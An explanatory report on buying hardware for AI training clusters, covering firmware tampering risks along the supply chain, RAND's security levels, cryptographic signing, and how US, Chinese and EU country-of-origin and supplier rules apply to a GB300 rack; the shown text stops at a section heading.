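# Hardware procurement for AI training clusters: country of origin, firmware integrity and cryptographic signing

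## What a training cluster is made of and where it can be tampered with

A training cluster is a group of computers used together to train a large AI model. Most of the arithmetic happens on accelerators, chips built for that job, such as NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs) and the tensor processing units (TPUs) that Google designs for its own use. A big cluster has tens of thousands of them. The organisation that trains the model seldom makes any of this equipment. It buys servers, switches and power units from other firms, and nearly every piece arrives with firmware, stored code that starts the device and runs it below the operating system.

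Hardware procurement means choosing those suppliers, agreeing terms with them and checking what they deliver. An office buying laptops mostly cares about price and reliability, but the buyer for a training cluster also worries that someone in the supply chain has deliberately altered the hardware or its firmware. GCSCC (2026), a cyber security centre at Oxford, counts people, processes, data and infrastructure as part of a supply chain, along with the businesses that make and move the goods.

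### Inside one rack

NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72 is a useful example because the company publishes both its parts and its firmware versions. It is a liquid-cooled cabinet that can draw 142 kilowatts. NVIDIA's *System Hardware & Components* lists 18 compute trays, which are flat drawers that each hold two general-purpose processors (CPUs) and four GPUs. Nine more trays hold the switches that link all 72 GPUs, so that software can treat them as one large processor.

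| Part | Number in one rack | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| GPU | 72 | Does the arithmetic of training |
| CPU | 36 | Runs the operating system and feeds the GPUs |
| ConnectX-8 network adapter | 72 | Carries traffic between GPUs in different racks |
| BlueField-3 card | 18 | Handles storage and outside traffic on its own small processors |
| NVSwitch chip | 18 | Passes data between GPUs inside the rack |
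| Management controller | 45 | Powers, monitors and reflashes a tray or card remotely |
| Power supply | 48 | Feeds the rack, from eight shelves of six |

That makes 309 devices, not counting the programmable logic chips, the second controller that manages each tray's GPU board, and the small security chips that check firmware. In April 2026 NVIDIA issued release 1.0.6 of the rack's software. The accompanying inventory, *Multi-Node System Software Stack Package Contents* (NVIDIA, 2026), lists separate firmware versions for almost all of these kinds of parts. The power shelves run code from two other companies, Delta and LiteON.

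NVIDIA's list omits optical transceivers (the plugs that turn electrical signals into light for the fibre between racks) and the units that control coolant pumps and valves. Both contain microcontrollers that run their own code, so a buyer could check everything on the list without checking that code.

The management controller, usually called a BMC, deserves the most attention. It is a small separate computer that stays on while the main processors are off. Each compute tray has one with its own network connection, as NVIDIA's *Appendix B* specifies. An administrator who follows NVIDIA's *Manual Addition of GB200/GB300 Rack Entries* hands the tray's power control to that connection. Under Lenovo's instructions for its compute trays, a web request with the controller's username and password is enough to read the version of every piece of firmware in the tray or to load new firmware. Whoever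 controls the BMC can therefore switch the machine off and try to change its code from anywhere that can reach the management network.

The BlueField card has similar access to data. In the set-up NVIDIA recommends, traffic arriving through the card passes through the card's processors before reaching the server. Altered firmware on the card could read or change that traffic, and the server's operating system would have no obvious way to detect this.

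### From design to data centre

NIST (2026), the American standards agency, divides the life of a piece of hardware into eight stages: design, development, manufacturing, packaging, integration, provisioning (loading keys and settings), maintenance and end of life. A GPU goes through all eight, and other companies handle it during most of them.

NVIDIA's engineers design the chip and write its firmware. One of them, or someone at a company that supplies NVIDIA with circuit blocks or design software, could insert a flaw. The flaw would be in every chip of that model, so comparing two chips would not reveal it. In the worst case, the attacker owns the designer. RAND (2024), an American policy research institute, catalogues one such attack, in which the CIA and German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and for decades had access to the classified information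 of dozens of countries.

NVIDIA owns no chip factory. Its *2026 Annual Review* (2026) lists the firms that manufacture for it, starting with the foundries that make the silicon wafers, TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea. A foundry works from finished circuit patterns. Someone there could add a few circuits, known as a hardware Trojan, but would need to understand a design with billions of transistors well enough to make the addition useful and get it past testing. They would also have little idea which customer would receive which chip.

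Next, a packaging factory mounts the GPU on a common base beside stacks of fast memory from SK Hynix, Micron or Samsung, and covers them with a lid. A worker could substitute a different chip at this point, and afterwards probably only X-rays or destructive inspection would reveal it.

Tampering becomes much easier once a board maker solders the packaged chip onto a circuit board. The board also carries the flash memory that stores firmware, and an attacker can replace a flash chip with ordinary soldering equipment and no knowledge of the GPU's circuits. Whether the GPU would run the altered firmware depends on its signature checks.

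Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai and Wistron then build boards into trays and trays into racks. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The classification, country of origin, and eligibility under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2026), a ruling on where a GB300 rack legally comes from, describes how the rack is assembled. Workers in Mexico mount finished compute trays from Taiwan with the cooling manifold, fill the manifold with coolant, add the power module and the network switch, run the cables, test the rack and pack it for the United States. The components come from China, Taiwan and Vietnam. Anyone on the factory floor with a cable and a password could load firmware onto a tray.

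The finished rack spends days or weeks switched off in lorries, ports and warehouses, often with nobody from the maker or the buyer present. A warehouse worker has far less technical skill than a chip engineer but can target a specific customer much more easily than a foundry worker can, because the customer's address is on the crate. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* recommends that the US government map shipping routes and handling procedures for AI hardware to find points where it could be tampered with.

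Installers and maintenance contractors handle the hardware once it reaches the data centre. RAND cites press reports that the attackers behind Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, set up several front companies to get one mechanic into the plant and broke into five vendors in preparation. Contractors also keep coming after installation. *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), reports that hardware in the largest AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly. Each failure can mean a replacement part bought in a hurry, probably with less scrutiny than the original order.

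NVIDIA has separate procedures for updating compute trays, switches, power shelves and network cards. The April inventory and the July one in NVIDIA's *DGX GBx00_Bx00_SPOD_NMC 2.3.1* (2026) list different versions for the management controller and the CPUs' start-up code, but the same versions for the power shelves. A buyer who inspected the rack in April and kept it up to date was running different code by the summer.

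At the stages described so far, tampering early is generally expensive and reaches every customer, while tampering late is cheaper and can target just one. Updates are an exception, because a malicious update arrives late and requires no physical changes to the hardware, yet can reach every customer at once. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders hid their code in updates to a widely used network-monitoring program. RAND lists Microsoft, Intel and Cisco, all suppliers to AI developers, among the affected companies.

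### What a buyer fears

Theft of model weights gets the most discussion. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who has them can run the model without the developer's restrictions. To steal them through the hardware, a thief needs a component that handles the weights in readable form and a way to get them out. The weights of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, take up terabytes. The BlueField card's management port runs at one gigabit per second, so it could send a terabyte in a little over two hours if nothing further along the network stopped it. RAND gives an example of a server for researchers with its output capped at 400 kilobytes an hour, which would take about 285 years to send the same terabyte. Even if a thief needed only a tenth of the data, which RAND thinks a defender should allow for, the transfer would take about 28 years. A strict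 limit on outgoing data can therefore prevent the theft of weights even when some of the firmware has been tampered with.

The same limit does little to protect other secrets. A valuable algorithmic idea may fit in a couple of lines of code, as Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres.

An attacker who wants to corrupt training doesn't need to send data out of the cluster. They only need a foothold in a component that can change numbers, such as the accelerator, its memory or a network adapter. The changes could follow a rule fixed in advance, which would leave no outside contact for a network monitor to detect. Thiergart warned that even covert sabotage, gradual at first and very hard to detect, could waste enough resources and hold back performance enough to set a developer well behind. Sabotage can also look identical to accidental faults such as silent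 data corruption, in which hardware produces a wrong result without raising an error.

Remote shutdown requires the least access and knowledge. An attacker can do it without touching the weights or understanding the training code, by reaching something that controls power or cooling, such as a management controller, a power shelf or a coolant pump. Guo and Tomlinson note that attacks on power and cooling systems can put a data centre out of service, and that the failure of a single server can halt a training run that lasts weeks. Building equipment is also a known route into a network. RAND cites the breach of the American retailer Target, where attackers entered the network through the heating and ventilation system and exposed the financial information of 110 million customers.

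Nevo adds that a company has little commercial reason to look for a backdoor planted by a foreign state, because the state might save it for wartime and the company's profits would not suffer until then.

Counterfeits come from a different kind of criminal, one who wants money and needs only a place in the resale chain, not access to the buyer's network. A counterfeit may be a used GPU sold as new or a weaker model with a changed label. The usual damage is poor performance and early failure, but the part's history is also unknown, so nobody can vouch for its firmware.

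### RAND's five security levels

How much tampering a buyer should try to prevent depends on the likely attacker. Most people in the field use the scale from the RAND report. RAND interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal model weights, and scored how feasible each was for attackers of increasing ability. It then defined five levels of protection, SL1 to SL5, and assigned security measures to each, with every level including the measures of those below it.

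| Level | Attackers it should stop | What it asks of hardware and its suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Recent devices with a built-in root of trust |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | A security review of every new vendor |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Purchases only from reviewed, reputable providers, avoiding firms with allegations of espionage |
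| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-level hackers | A source-code audit of all hardware used on devices |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Hardware developed in-house, or recommended by very reliable sources such as the national security community |

The root of trust in the first row is the hardware and fixed code that a device's other checks rely on.

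The big jump is at SL4, which calls for auditing vendors' source code. Reviewing a vendor mostly means reading documents and asking questions, but an audit requires the vendor to hand over its code. RAND called network cards and GPUs, the parts that matter most in a training cluster, "a particularly large gap" in this respect. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5. Thiergart's informal estimate in May 2025 was that most frontier developers had nearly finished SL2 and were working towards a solid SL3, with some much lower. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues have since drafted a standard for SL5, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026).

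The scale has two weaknesses for a hardware buyer. RAND designed it around the theft of weights and excluded the integrity and availability of models, so a cluster could meet SL3 and still be easy to switch off. The experts also disagreed widely about how feasible supply chain attacks are, especially for strong attackers. The SL4 and SL5 rows therefore have less agreement behind them than the SL1 and SL2 rows.

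RAND's rules require production systems to install security updates within 21 days at SL2 and critical ones within seven days at SL3. Both deadlines cover firmware. They shorten the time in which an attacker can use a known flaw, but also the time the buyer has to examine new code before running it.

### Hashes and key pairs

Nearly every check on firmware uses two tools from cryptography. The first is the hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. With the common method SHA-256, the word "hello" gives a 64-character string beginning 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives a completely different string beginning 185f8db3. A firmware file of many megabytes also gives 64 characters, and changing any part of the file changes the hash. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same SHA-256 hash.

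RAND's SL3 uses a gold image, a protected, hashed master copy of the software that guards the weights. The operator frequently compares the copies in use against it. A mismatch may mean a break-in or a mistake.

Comparing hashes can confirm that two files match, but not who approved them. To show that it approved a file, the maker uses a pair of mathematically linked keys, keeping one private and publishing the other. A toy example of RSA, a widely used scheme, shows how this works. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the firmware's hash is 4. The maker raises 4 to the power of 7, which gives 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the digital signature. Anyone can check the signature by raising 16 to the power of 3, which gives 4,096, and dividing by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the hash. If someone alters the firmware so that its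 hash becomes 5, the check still gives 4, and the mismatch exposes the change.

With numbers this small, a forger could work out the private key in a minute, since 33 is 3 times 11. Current RSA keys use numbers more than six hundred digits long, and no publicly known method can recover the private key from those in a useful time. NVIDIA supplies its public key files alongside several of the signed firmware bundles for the GB300.

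### Three questions about the same machine

The buyer of a new rack needs to find out who made it, what code is in it and how it behaves. Contracts, customs declarations and custody records provide evidence of who made it. Hashes and signatures help the buyer check the code. The buyer can observe the rack's behaviour only by running it, using error logs, temperatures, power draw and the results of test calculations.

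Checking a component's origin, firmware or circuitry reveals little about the other two. A tray from an honest assembler can still carry an old firmware version with a known flaw, and a chip with a hidden circuit (a hardware Trojan) can run genuine code. When an accelerator returns a wrong sum, the cause may be an ordinary defect, bad firmware or a Trojan, and the error log alone will rarely show which. In a data centre where something breaks every day, the technician will usually swap the part and restart the job.

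## What country of origin means, and the rules that use it

Every rack that crosses a border has a country of origin on its customs papers, which is usually what a buyer finds first when trying to learn who made the machine. Customs officers use it mainly to work out duties. Neither they nor the courts that shaped their method were trying to find out who could have tampered with the goods.

People use "country of origin" to mean at least four different things. In law it usually means the country where a product last went through a substantial transformation, a process that turned it into a different article. Agencies that apply the Buy American Act, a 1933 law favouring American goods in federal purchases, look at domestic content, the share of a product's parts, by cost, that is made in the United States. Rules about espionage mostly depend on who owns or controls the company, wherever its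 factories are. A security engineer who asks where a server comes from may want to know who wrote its firmware.

The GB300 rack gets a different answer each time.

| Meaning of "origin" | What settles it | Answer for a GB300 rack assembled in Mexico |
|---|---|---|
| Last substantial transformation | Where the product last became a new and different article | Taiwan |
| Domestic content | American parts as a share of the cost of all parts | Probably a small share, because the finished trays come from Taiwan |
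| Ownership or control | Who owns the maker, and which government can direct it | Varies by part: NVIDIA is American, the assembler Pegatron is Taiwanese, SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean |
| Authorship of the firmware | Who wrote the code and who compiled it | NVIDIA issues most of it, Delta and LiteON supply the power shelves' code, and the authors of code in small parts such as coolant pumps can be hard to trace |

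A manufactured product passes the Buy American test if its maker builds it in the United States and American parts make up more than a set share of the cost of all its parts. Federal purchasing rules put that share at 65% for goods delivered from 2024 to 2028 and at 75% from 2029. Suppose a company in Texas builds a server from $200,000 of Taiwanese GPUs and $50,000 of American parts. American parts make up only 20% of the $250,000 total, so the server fails, even though much of the GPUs' price goes to an American designer.

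The test rarely determines the outcome of a server purchase. Agencies have long had an exemption for commercial information technology. For purchases under international trade agreements, they apply substantial transformation instead, and accept goods from the United States or from designated countries, which include Taiwan but not China.

### The substantial transformation test

Federal buyers use a version of the test from the Trade Agreements Act of 1979. A product made from foreign materials originates in the country where a manufacturer turned them into an article with a different name, character or use. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Notice of Issuance of Final Determination Concerning Neat Board Pro* (2025), a ruling on a video-conferencing screen, collects the main precedents. Officials consider where the parts came from, how much work the manufacturer did on them, what it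 spent on design, how it tested the product and how much skill the work required. No single factor is decisive, so the outcome can be hard to predict.

Assembly alone rarely changes a product's country of origin. In 2016 an American court ruled that a flashlight assembled in the United States almost entirely from Chinese parts was still a product of China. The judge noted that courts are reluctant to find a change of character when the parts undergo no physical change, or a change of use when they already had a fixed purpose on arrival.

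Customs officials have long accepted that soldering a large number of components onto a bare circuit board makes a new article, because the work takes time, skill and careful quality control. Attaching wires to a finished board and fitting it into a case does not make a new article.

Under this pattern, a server's legal origin tends to be the country where its main boards were soldered. That is also a sensible place for a buyer to look, because someone there could easily swap a flash chip. But most of what happens to the machine afterwards doesn't count under the test, and large numbers of cheap parts count for little. Most of the components in the video-conferencing screen came from China, but officials ruled it a product of Taiwan because the Taiwanese components cost more in total and had more important functions.

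### A Taiwanese rack from Mexico

Pegatron, a contract manufacturer, asked U.S. Customs and Border Protection about the GB300 rack through its Texas subsidiary on 16 March 2026. The agency replied on 31 March that the Taiwanese trays gave the rack its character, because they do the computing, and that assembly in Mexico had not turned them into a different article. The rack therefore counts as Taiwanese for the extra tariffs that the United States imposes on goods from particular countries.

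In the same letter, officials also treated the rack as North American because they classified it as a digital processing unit. Under the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, those units are on a short list of goods that qualify for preferential duty whenever they arrive from another member country, regardless of their earlier history. An importer could therefore truthfully give either origin, depending on the tariff.

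The decision does not address firmware. The officials accepted the importer's statement that the trays were of Taiwanese origin and did not examine where the chips inside them came from. They warned that the ruling holds only if the importer's facts are accurate and complete, and that the agency may check them later. If technicians in Mexico loaded new code onto all 18 trays while testing the rack, the trays would still do the computing, so the country of origin would presumably still be Taiwan.

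### Software written in China and compiled in America

In August 2025, U.S. Customs and Border Protection considered the origin of FLY Server, a software-only product from the American company AvePoint that moves documents into Microsoft's SharePoint and Microsoft 365. The agency's *Notice of Issuance of Final Determination Concerning FLY Server* (2025) breaks down the development hours by step and country. Of the total hours, 68% were worked in the United States and 32% in China.

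Writing the source code, the human-readable text of the program, took 25% of all hours, and programmers in China did four fifths of that work. Staff in China also did two thirds of the testing. The American team designed the interface and the architecture, and only that team could see the complete source code. It joined the separate modules and compiled them, using a program that translates source code into object code, the ones and zeros that a processor can execute.

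The officials did not need to weigh the hours, because they have consistently held that compiling is a substantial transformation. They reason that it changes the name from source code to object code, the character from computer code to finished software, and the use from instructions to an executable program. They had reached the same conclusion in 2013 about code written in China, and in 2016 about code from Malaysia. They did not decide whether the FLY Server also qualifies as a "U.S.-made end product", and suggested that AvePoint ask the agency buying it.

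Under this reasoning, a firmware vendor could employ programmers anywhere, run the compiler in Texas for a few minutes and describe the result as last transformed in the United States. Any backdoor in the source code would remain in the compiled firmware. AvePoint's arrangement had some security value because one team saw all the code and corrected it before release, but the legal outcome did not depend on that.

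A buyer who cares about firmware therefore needs to ask both who wrote and reviewed the source code and who controls the computers that compile it. An intruder on those computers can add code that appears nowhere in the source, so even a careful source review would miss it.

### Loading code onto a chip

Firmware usually reaches a buyer inside a device, and older case law addresses how programming a device affects its origin. *Data General v. United States* (1982) concerned PROMs, memory chips that leave the factory blank. Programming one opens or closes tiny fuses inside it, which stores a pattern permanently. The court held that programming a foreign PROM in the United States made it an American article, because the programming gave the chip its function and physically changed it. As customs officials summarise the case, the reasoning depends on the act of programming, not on who wrote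 the pattern.

It is unclear how far this applies to the flash chips that hold a server's firmware. They have no fuses to blow, and anyone with the right access can rewrite them.

Loading firmware has counted for less in deciding the origin of a finished machine. In 2023 officials considered laser printers whose main circuit boards came from a factory in Mexico, where workers also loaded firmware from the United States and the Philippines. They ruled that the printers were Chinese because the scanner, the power supply and the rest of the printing mechanism came from China. By the same logic, a server's origin probably wouldn't change if an American company replaced all the firmware on a Chinese server, or if a Taiwanese server ran Chinese code.

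### American rules that name suppliers

A product's legal country of origin reveals little about who controls its maker, so Congress has written most of its hardware security rules around companies. The government bars listed suppliers and their affiliates, wherever they make their goods. Most of these rules bind only federal agencies and the firms that sell to them, so an AI developer with no government customers could lawfully install equipment that the rules keep out of federal purchases.

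| Rule | Whom it binds | What it restricts | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 889 (defence act for 2019) | Federal agencies and their contractors | Buying or using listed Chinese telecoms and camera equipment | In force |
| Section 5949 (defence act for 2023) | Federal agencies and their suppliers | Products and services that include chips from SMIC, CXMT or YMTC | Ban starts 23 December 2027; detailed rule apparently still a proposal |
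| Section 1260H list, with Section 805 (defence acts for 2021 and 2024) | The Department of Defense and its suppliers | Buying from listed Chinese military companies | Direct purchases barred since 30 June 2026, indirect ones from 30 June 2027 |
| Section 1513 (defence act for 2026) | Defence contractors that develop or host AI | To follow from a security framework | Framework apparently still in preparation |
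| FCC Covered List | Anyone selling electronic equipment in the United States | Equipment, and now some components, from listed companies | Component rule in force since 13 October 2026 |

#### Section 889

Section 889 is the oldest of these rules and in one respect still the broadest. It covers telecommunications and video surveillance equipment from Huawei, ZTE and several other Chinese firms. Part A bars agencies from buying this equipment, and Part B bars them from contracting with companies that use it. National Law Review's *Decoupling from Chinese Chips* stresses that Part B applies even where the use has nothing to do with government work. A developer with a federal contract would therefore have to keep Huawei switches out of its ordinary offices as well as its training cluster. A contractor that discovers covered equipment during a contract has one business day to report it.

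#### Section 5949

From 23 December 2027, agencies may not buy electronic products or services that include semiconductors from three Chinese companies. SMIC is a foundry that makes chips to other firms' designs, CXMT makes working memory and YMTC makes flash storage. The ban also covers their subsidiaries, affiliates and successors. The Secretary of Defense or the Secretary of Commerce can add any company they find to be owned by, controlled by or "otherwise connected to" the government of China, Russia, North Korea or Iran. The phrase "otherwise connected to" could cover a great many firms.

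The rules are stricter for critical systems, chiefly those for intelligence, military command and weapons. For these, an agency may not buy a product that uses another product containing a covered chip. The FAR Council (2026), the group of agencies that writes federal purchasing rules, gives the example of a ground station that controls a drone containing such a chip. The agency could not buy the station, even if every chip in it came from an approved maker.

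Congress named none of the companies that make the GB300's fast memory, but the rack also holds storage drives, power controllers and many other small chips whose makers the buyer may not know. The ban covers commercial IT services as well as goods, so a developer that sells an agency access to a model is probably selling a covered service and would have to consider the servers that run it. Unlike Section 889, the ban doesn't cover equipment that a contractor uses only for other customers.

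The exemptions are wide:

- Agencies may keep equipment that they acquired before the start date, and may go on buying spare parts for it throughout its life.
- Commercial products with no alternative source have until 23 December 2028.
- Most commercial services outside IT and telecoms are exempt, and so are services incidental to a contract, such as the contractor's payroll.
- If the government adds a company to the list after signing a contract, the ban generally does not apply to that company's chips under that contract.
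- The head of an agency can waive the ban for up to two years at a time, and can renew the waiver, after consulting other departments about supply and national security.

The spare-parts exemption could matter most in a large data centre, where parts fail so often that an older cluster could keep receiving covered chips for years after the ban begins.

Before bidding, a seller must make a "reasonable inquiry" into the chips in its products and certify the result. If it cannot find out, it has to get its suppliers to inquire and certify. It does not need an outside audit, and according to Crowell & Moring's *Section 5949 Proposed Rule Puts the FAR Council's Chips on the Table* (2026), the FAR Council decided not to require documentary proof. After winning the contract, the seller has 72 hours to report any covered chip it finds or suspects, although Congress had allowed up to 60 days. A seller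 that reports on time is safe from civil liability, but if it built the product itself, it must also show a documented effort to find and remove the chips.

The FAR Council expects these inquiries to take 45,900 prime contractors 12 hours each per year, or 550,800 hours in total, and 229,500 subcontractors about four hours each. It expects only 459 firms a year to report a covered chip after winning a contract. It estimates that the whole scheme would cost the public and the government about $1.86 billion over ten years, including $530 million in the first year.

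Twelve hours is very little time to trace the chips in even one GB300 rack, which has 309 main devices and an unknown number of smaller parts. Most certificates will probably rely on certificates from suppliers further down the chain. They would still be useful, because a buyer would have someone to hold responsible if a covered chip turned up, but few would be based on a physical inspection of the hardware.

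The rule may also help private buyers, because some chip companies in the government's supply chain would have to tell their non-government customers when a product includes a covered chip, though a website notice could be enough.

The final rule is late. Mondaq's *(Don't) Let The Chips Fall Where They May* (2024) gives the statutory deadline as 23 December 2025, but the FAR Council published its proposal only on 17 February 2026, took comments until 20 April, and does not appear to have issued a final rule since. Congress set the ban's start date in the law itself, so sellers cannot count on the delay to postpone it.

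#### The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies

Section 1260H requires the Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War, to list Chinese military companies that operate in the United States. A company qualifies if it has ties of ownership, control or affiliation to the Chinese armed forces, or if it contributes to "military-civil fusion", China's policy of sharing technology between civilian industry and the military. According to Mondaq's *U.S. Department Of War Expands Section 1260H List* (2026), the first version had 47 names and the 8 June 2026 version has 188. The June additions included Alibaba, Baidu and Innolight, which makes optical components for data centres. CXMT and YMTC stayed on the list.

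A listing used to do little more than damage a company's reputation, and Americans may generally still trade with listed companies. But since 30 June 2026, Section 805 has barred the Pentagon from signing, renewing or extending a contract with a listed company or a company it controls. This phase also covers subcontracts (Holland & Knight, 2026). From 30 June 2027, the ban will extend to listed companies' products that reach the Pentagon through other sellers (ExecutiveGov, 2026).

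There is an exception for components, which JD Supra's *Defense Contractors’ Restrictions When Contracting with Chinese Companies* describes as covering parts used in an unlisted company's end product. If so, the 2027 ban would probably stop a reseller from supplying the Pentagon with loose Innolight transceivers but allow the same transceivers inside an unlisted company's finished network equipment. The risk from altered firmware would be the same in both cases.

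The list also changes quickly. In February 2026 the Pentagon published and almost immediately withdrew a version that appeared to leave out CXMT and YMTC. In July, the Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) told contracting officers not to treat Alibaba as a Chinese military company based on its listing. A purchasing team still using a copy of the list downloaded in June would be following the wrong rules.

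Even the Pentagon can get ownership wrong. In June 2026 it listed WuXi AppTec, a Chinese drug-development company, partly because of a "5.32% stake" connected with a Chinese aviation group. A judge blocked the listing in August. National Law Review's *BIOSECURE Act Update* explains that the figure was the share of a fund's own portfolio invested in WuXi AppTec, and that the fund owned only about 0.001% of the company. Mint's *What is WuXi AppTec* (2026) reported the company's removal from the list in November. Buyers of cluster hardware could make similar mistakes when working out who owns a maker of fans or power controllers, since they have far fewer investigators than the Pentagon.

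#### Section 1513

Section 1513, which became law on 18 December 2025, requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI systems it acquires, and then to make contractors follow it. The section names no companies. The framework must cover supply chain risks, including counterfeit parts, as well as tampering, theft and insider threats. Its strictest requirements, for the most capable systems, must give protection similar to that of national security systems. The Pentagon must also weigh the downside of slowing AI development.

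It is uncertain whether the law covers accelerators and their firmware. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) defines the covered technology as an AI system and "all associated components" involved in developing and deploying it. Its examples are source code, model weights, methods, data and evaluation software, with no mention of hardware. The Pentagon could reasonably read "components" to include chips, since the law's reference to counterfeit parts makes little sense otherwise, but a contractor cannot safely assume it will.

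Congress wanted the Pentagon to build the framework, as far as possible, on existing schemes such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which the Pentagon uses to check contractors' security. But in July 2026, *US DoW suspends CMMC Phase II requirements for defence contractors* (Singsit, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had suspended the scheme's next phase, due that November, because of the burden on small firms. It is now less certain how the requirements for AI hardware will be written into contracts.

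#### The FCC's Covered List

Rules from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, can affect buyers who never deal with the government. Almost every electronic product needs FCC authorisation before sale in the United States, even if it emits radio waves only as a side effect of running. Equipment on the FCC's Covered List cannot be authorised. The list began with certain equipment from named companies, such as Huawei's telecoms gear and Hikvision's surveillance cameras. In October 2025 the FCC extended it to products containing radio modules from named companies.

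In July 2026 the FCC voted to tighten its rules on components. Since 13 October, a product cannot get authorisation if it contains a "logic-bearing component" from a named company that could not get authorisation for that kind of product. Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026) describes the first enforcement, announced on 22 October. The FCC blocked a dashboard camera and a wireless video transmitter because both contained chips from HiSilicon, Huawei's chip subsidiary.

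The effect on a training cluster depends on the kind of equipment. Huawei cannot get authorisation for telecoms equipment, so a network switch with a HiSilicon chip would probably be refused. A compute tray is less obviously telecoms equipment, so it is harder to predict whether one with such a chip would be authorised.

Manufacturers also lack a complete list of the component makers to avoid. Since 2023, companies on the Covered List have had to tell the FCC which of their subsidiaries make finished equipment, but not which make components. Huawei filed its list that year and never updated it. The list omits HiSilicon, the company involved in the first two enforcement cases.

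Since December 2025 the FCC has also listed whole categories of foreign-produced goods, whoever makes them. So far these are drones, consumer routers, power inverters that connect to the grid, and advanced robots, so ordinary data-centre equipment is not included. A manufacturer can ask the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security for an exemption, but must commit to moving production to the United States. Products already authorised may stay on sale only if they remain identical to the approved version. The FCC has issued blanket waivers for certain software and firmware updates, because this rule would otherwise have blocked security patches.

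### China and the European Union

China also restricts foreign hardware, mainly from American suppliers. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Beijing had told new data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete were told to remove any foreign chips they had already installed, or cancel plans to buy them.

A larger plan was still in draft in June 2026. According to *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026), the government would spend about 2 trillion yuan over five years on a national network of AI data centres, run mostly by state telecoms companies. Local suppliers would provide at least 80% of the core technology, including the AI chips. Like the Buy American test, the plan sets a percentage, but its reported wording concerns who supplies the technology rather than where the parts were made. A Chinese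 company's chip made in a foreign foundry might therefore count towards the 80%, though much would depend on how officials define "core technology".

Chinese buyers had already moved some way toward domestic suppliers. The Standard (2026), in a Reuters story citing the research firm IDC, reported that companies shipped 2.008 million AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026. NVIDIA shipped 678,000 of them, 44% fewer than a year earlier, and had 34% of the market. Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000, and had 28%. Alibaba's chip unit had 7% and Baidu's had 4%, so Alibaba and Baidu, both of which the Pentagon added to its list in June, were gaining from Beijing's preference for domestic suppliers.

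The shipment figures cannot show how much of NVIDIA's decline came from China's rules, because American export controls also limit which chips NVIDIA may sell in China. Beijing makes Chinese companies seek approval to import the chips that those controls still allow. Either government's restrictions would have reduced sales on their own.

The European Union has so far left most of these decisions to its member states. Its 5G toolbox, issued in 2020, recommends that they restrict high-risk suppliers in mobile networks but does not require it. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act that would allow binding restrictions across 18 critical sectors, including digital infrastructure. The Commission could designate countries that raise cybersecurity concerns, and the restrictions would apply to suppliers based in those countries or controlled by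 companies from them. A factory in Poland could therefore count as high-risk because of its owner. Mobile operators would have 36 months to remove key components after the Commission published a list of high-risk suppliers.

The European Parliament and the member states must agree on a text before any of this binds a buyer, and that often takes more than a year. A European company ordering a cluster in late 2026 would therefore have to choose equipment without knowing which suppliers the restrictions will cover, and that equipment may still be running when they take effect.

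## Whether a supplier's country is a good guide to risk

Governments on both sides of the Pacific now exclude hardware suppliers because of the state behind them, and a private buyer can follow the same reasoning without any law requiring it. The argument has four premises:

1. A state can compel the firms under its jurisdiction to act for it.
2. A supplier can hide a harmful function in its product.
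3. The buyer cannot reliably find that function.
4. Excluding the country's suppliers removes the risk at a bearable cost.

The reasons for treating a supplier's country as a risk have to apply to the particular part being bought. A buyer might sensibly refuse a country's management controllers but accept its cooling hoses, because only the controllers can reflash a server's firmware.

### Compulsion by the state

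The usual evidence that China can compel suppliers to help its intelligence services is Article 7 of its 2017 National Intelligence Law, which requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work. Nikakhtar (2024) argued in *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition*, testimony to a commission that advises Congress, that Chinese law and the Communist Party officials inside companies leave firms no real choice. If so, a supplier's clean record is little reassurance, because an order to cooperate could come after the buyer has installed the equipment.

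Nikakhtar, a trade lawyer and former Commerce Department official, was arguing for tougher policy, and the law's text is open to dispute. The law doesn't mention backdoors, and Huawei has given foreign regulators legal opinions that it creates no power to demand them. The common reply is that a Chinese company could hardly take the security services to court, whatever the law's wording. That seems right, though outsiders cannot observe how often the services give such orders or what happens to a firm that is slow to comply.

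The United States also has this power. Section 702 of its Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government require American communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. China restricts American semiconductors and computers on security grounds, in what the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, described as a "mirror-image campaign". A Brazilian buyer who distrusts hardware because of the intelligence laws in its supplier's country has a reason to distrust American and Chinese hardware alike. To choose between them, the buyer has to judge which government would want to harm it, and intelligence laws don't show that.

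A state can also get into a supplier's products without having jurisdiction over the supplier. The intruders behind the SolarWinds attack, whom the American government identified as Russian intelligence, altered the American company's updates without its cooperation. Intelligence agencies have intercepted equipment in transit. Excluding every Chinese supplier removes China's least conspicuous route, which is through companies under its jurisdiction. That may still be worth doing if China is the buyer's main worry.

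### Crypto AG

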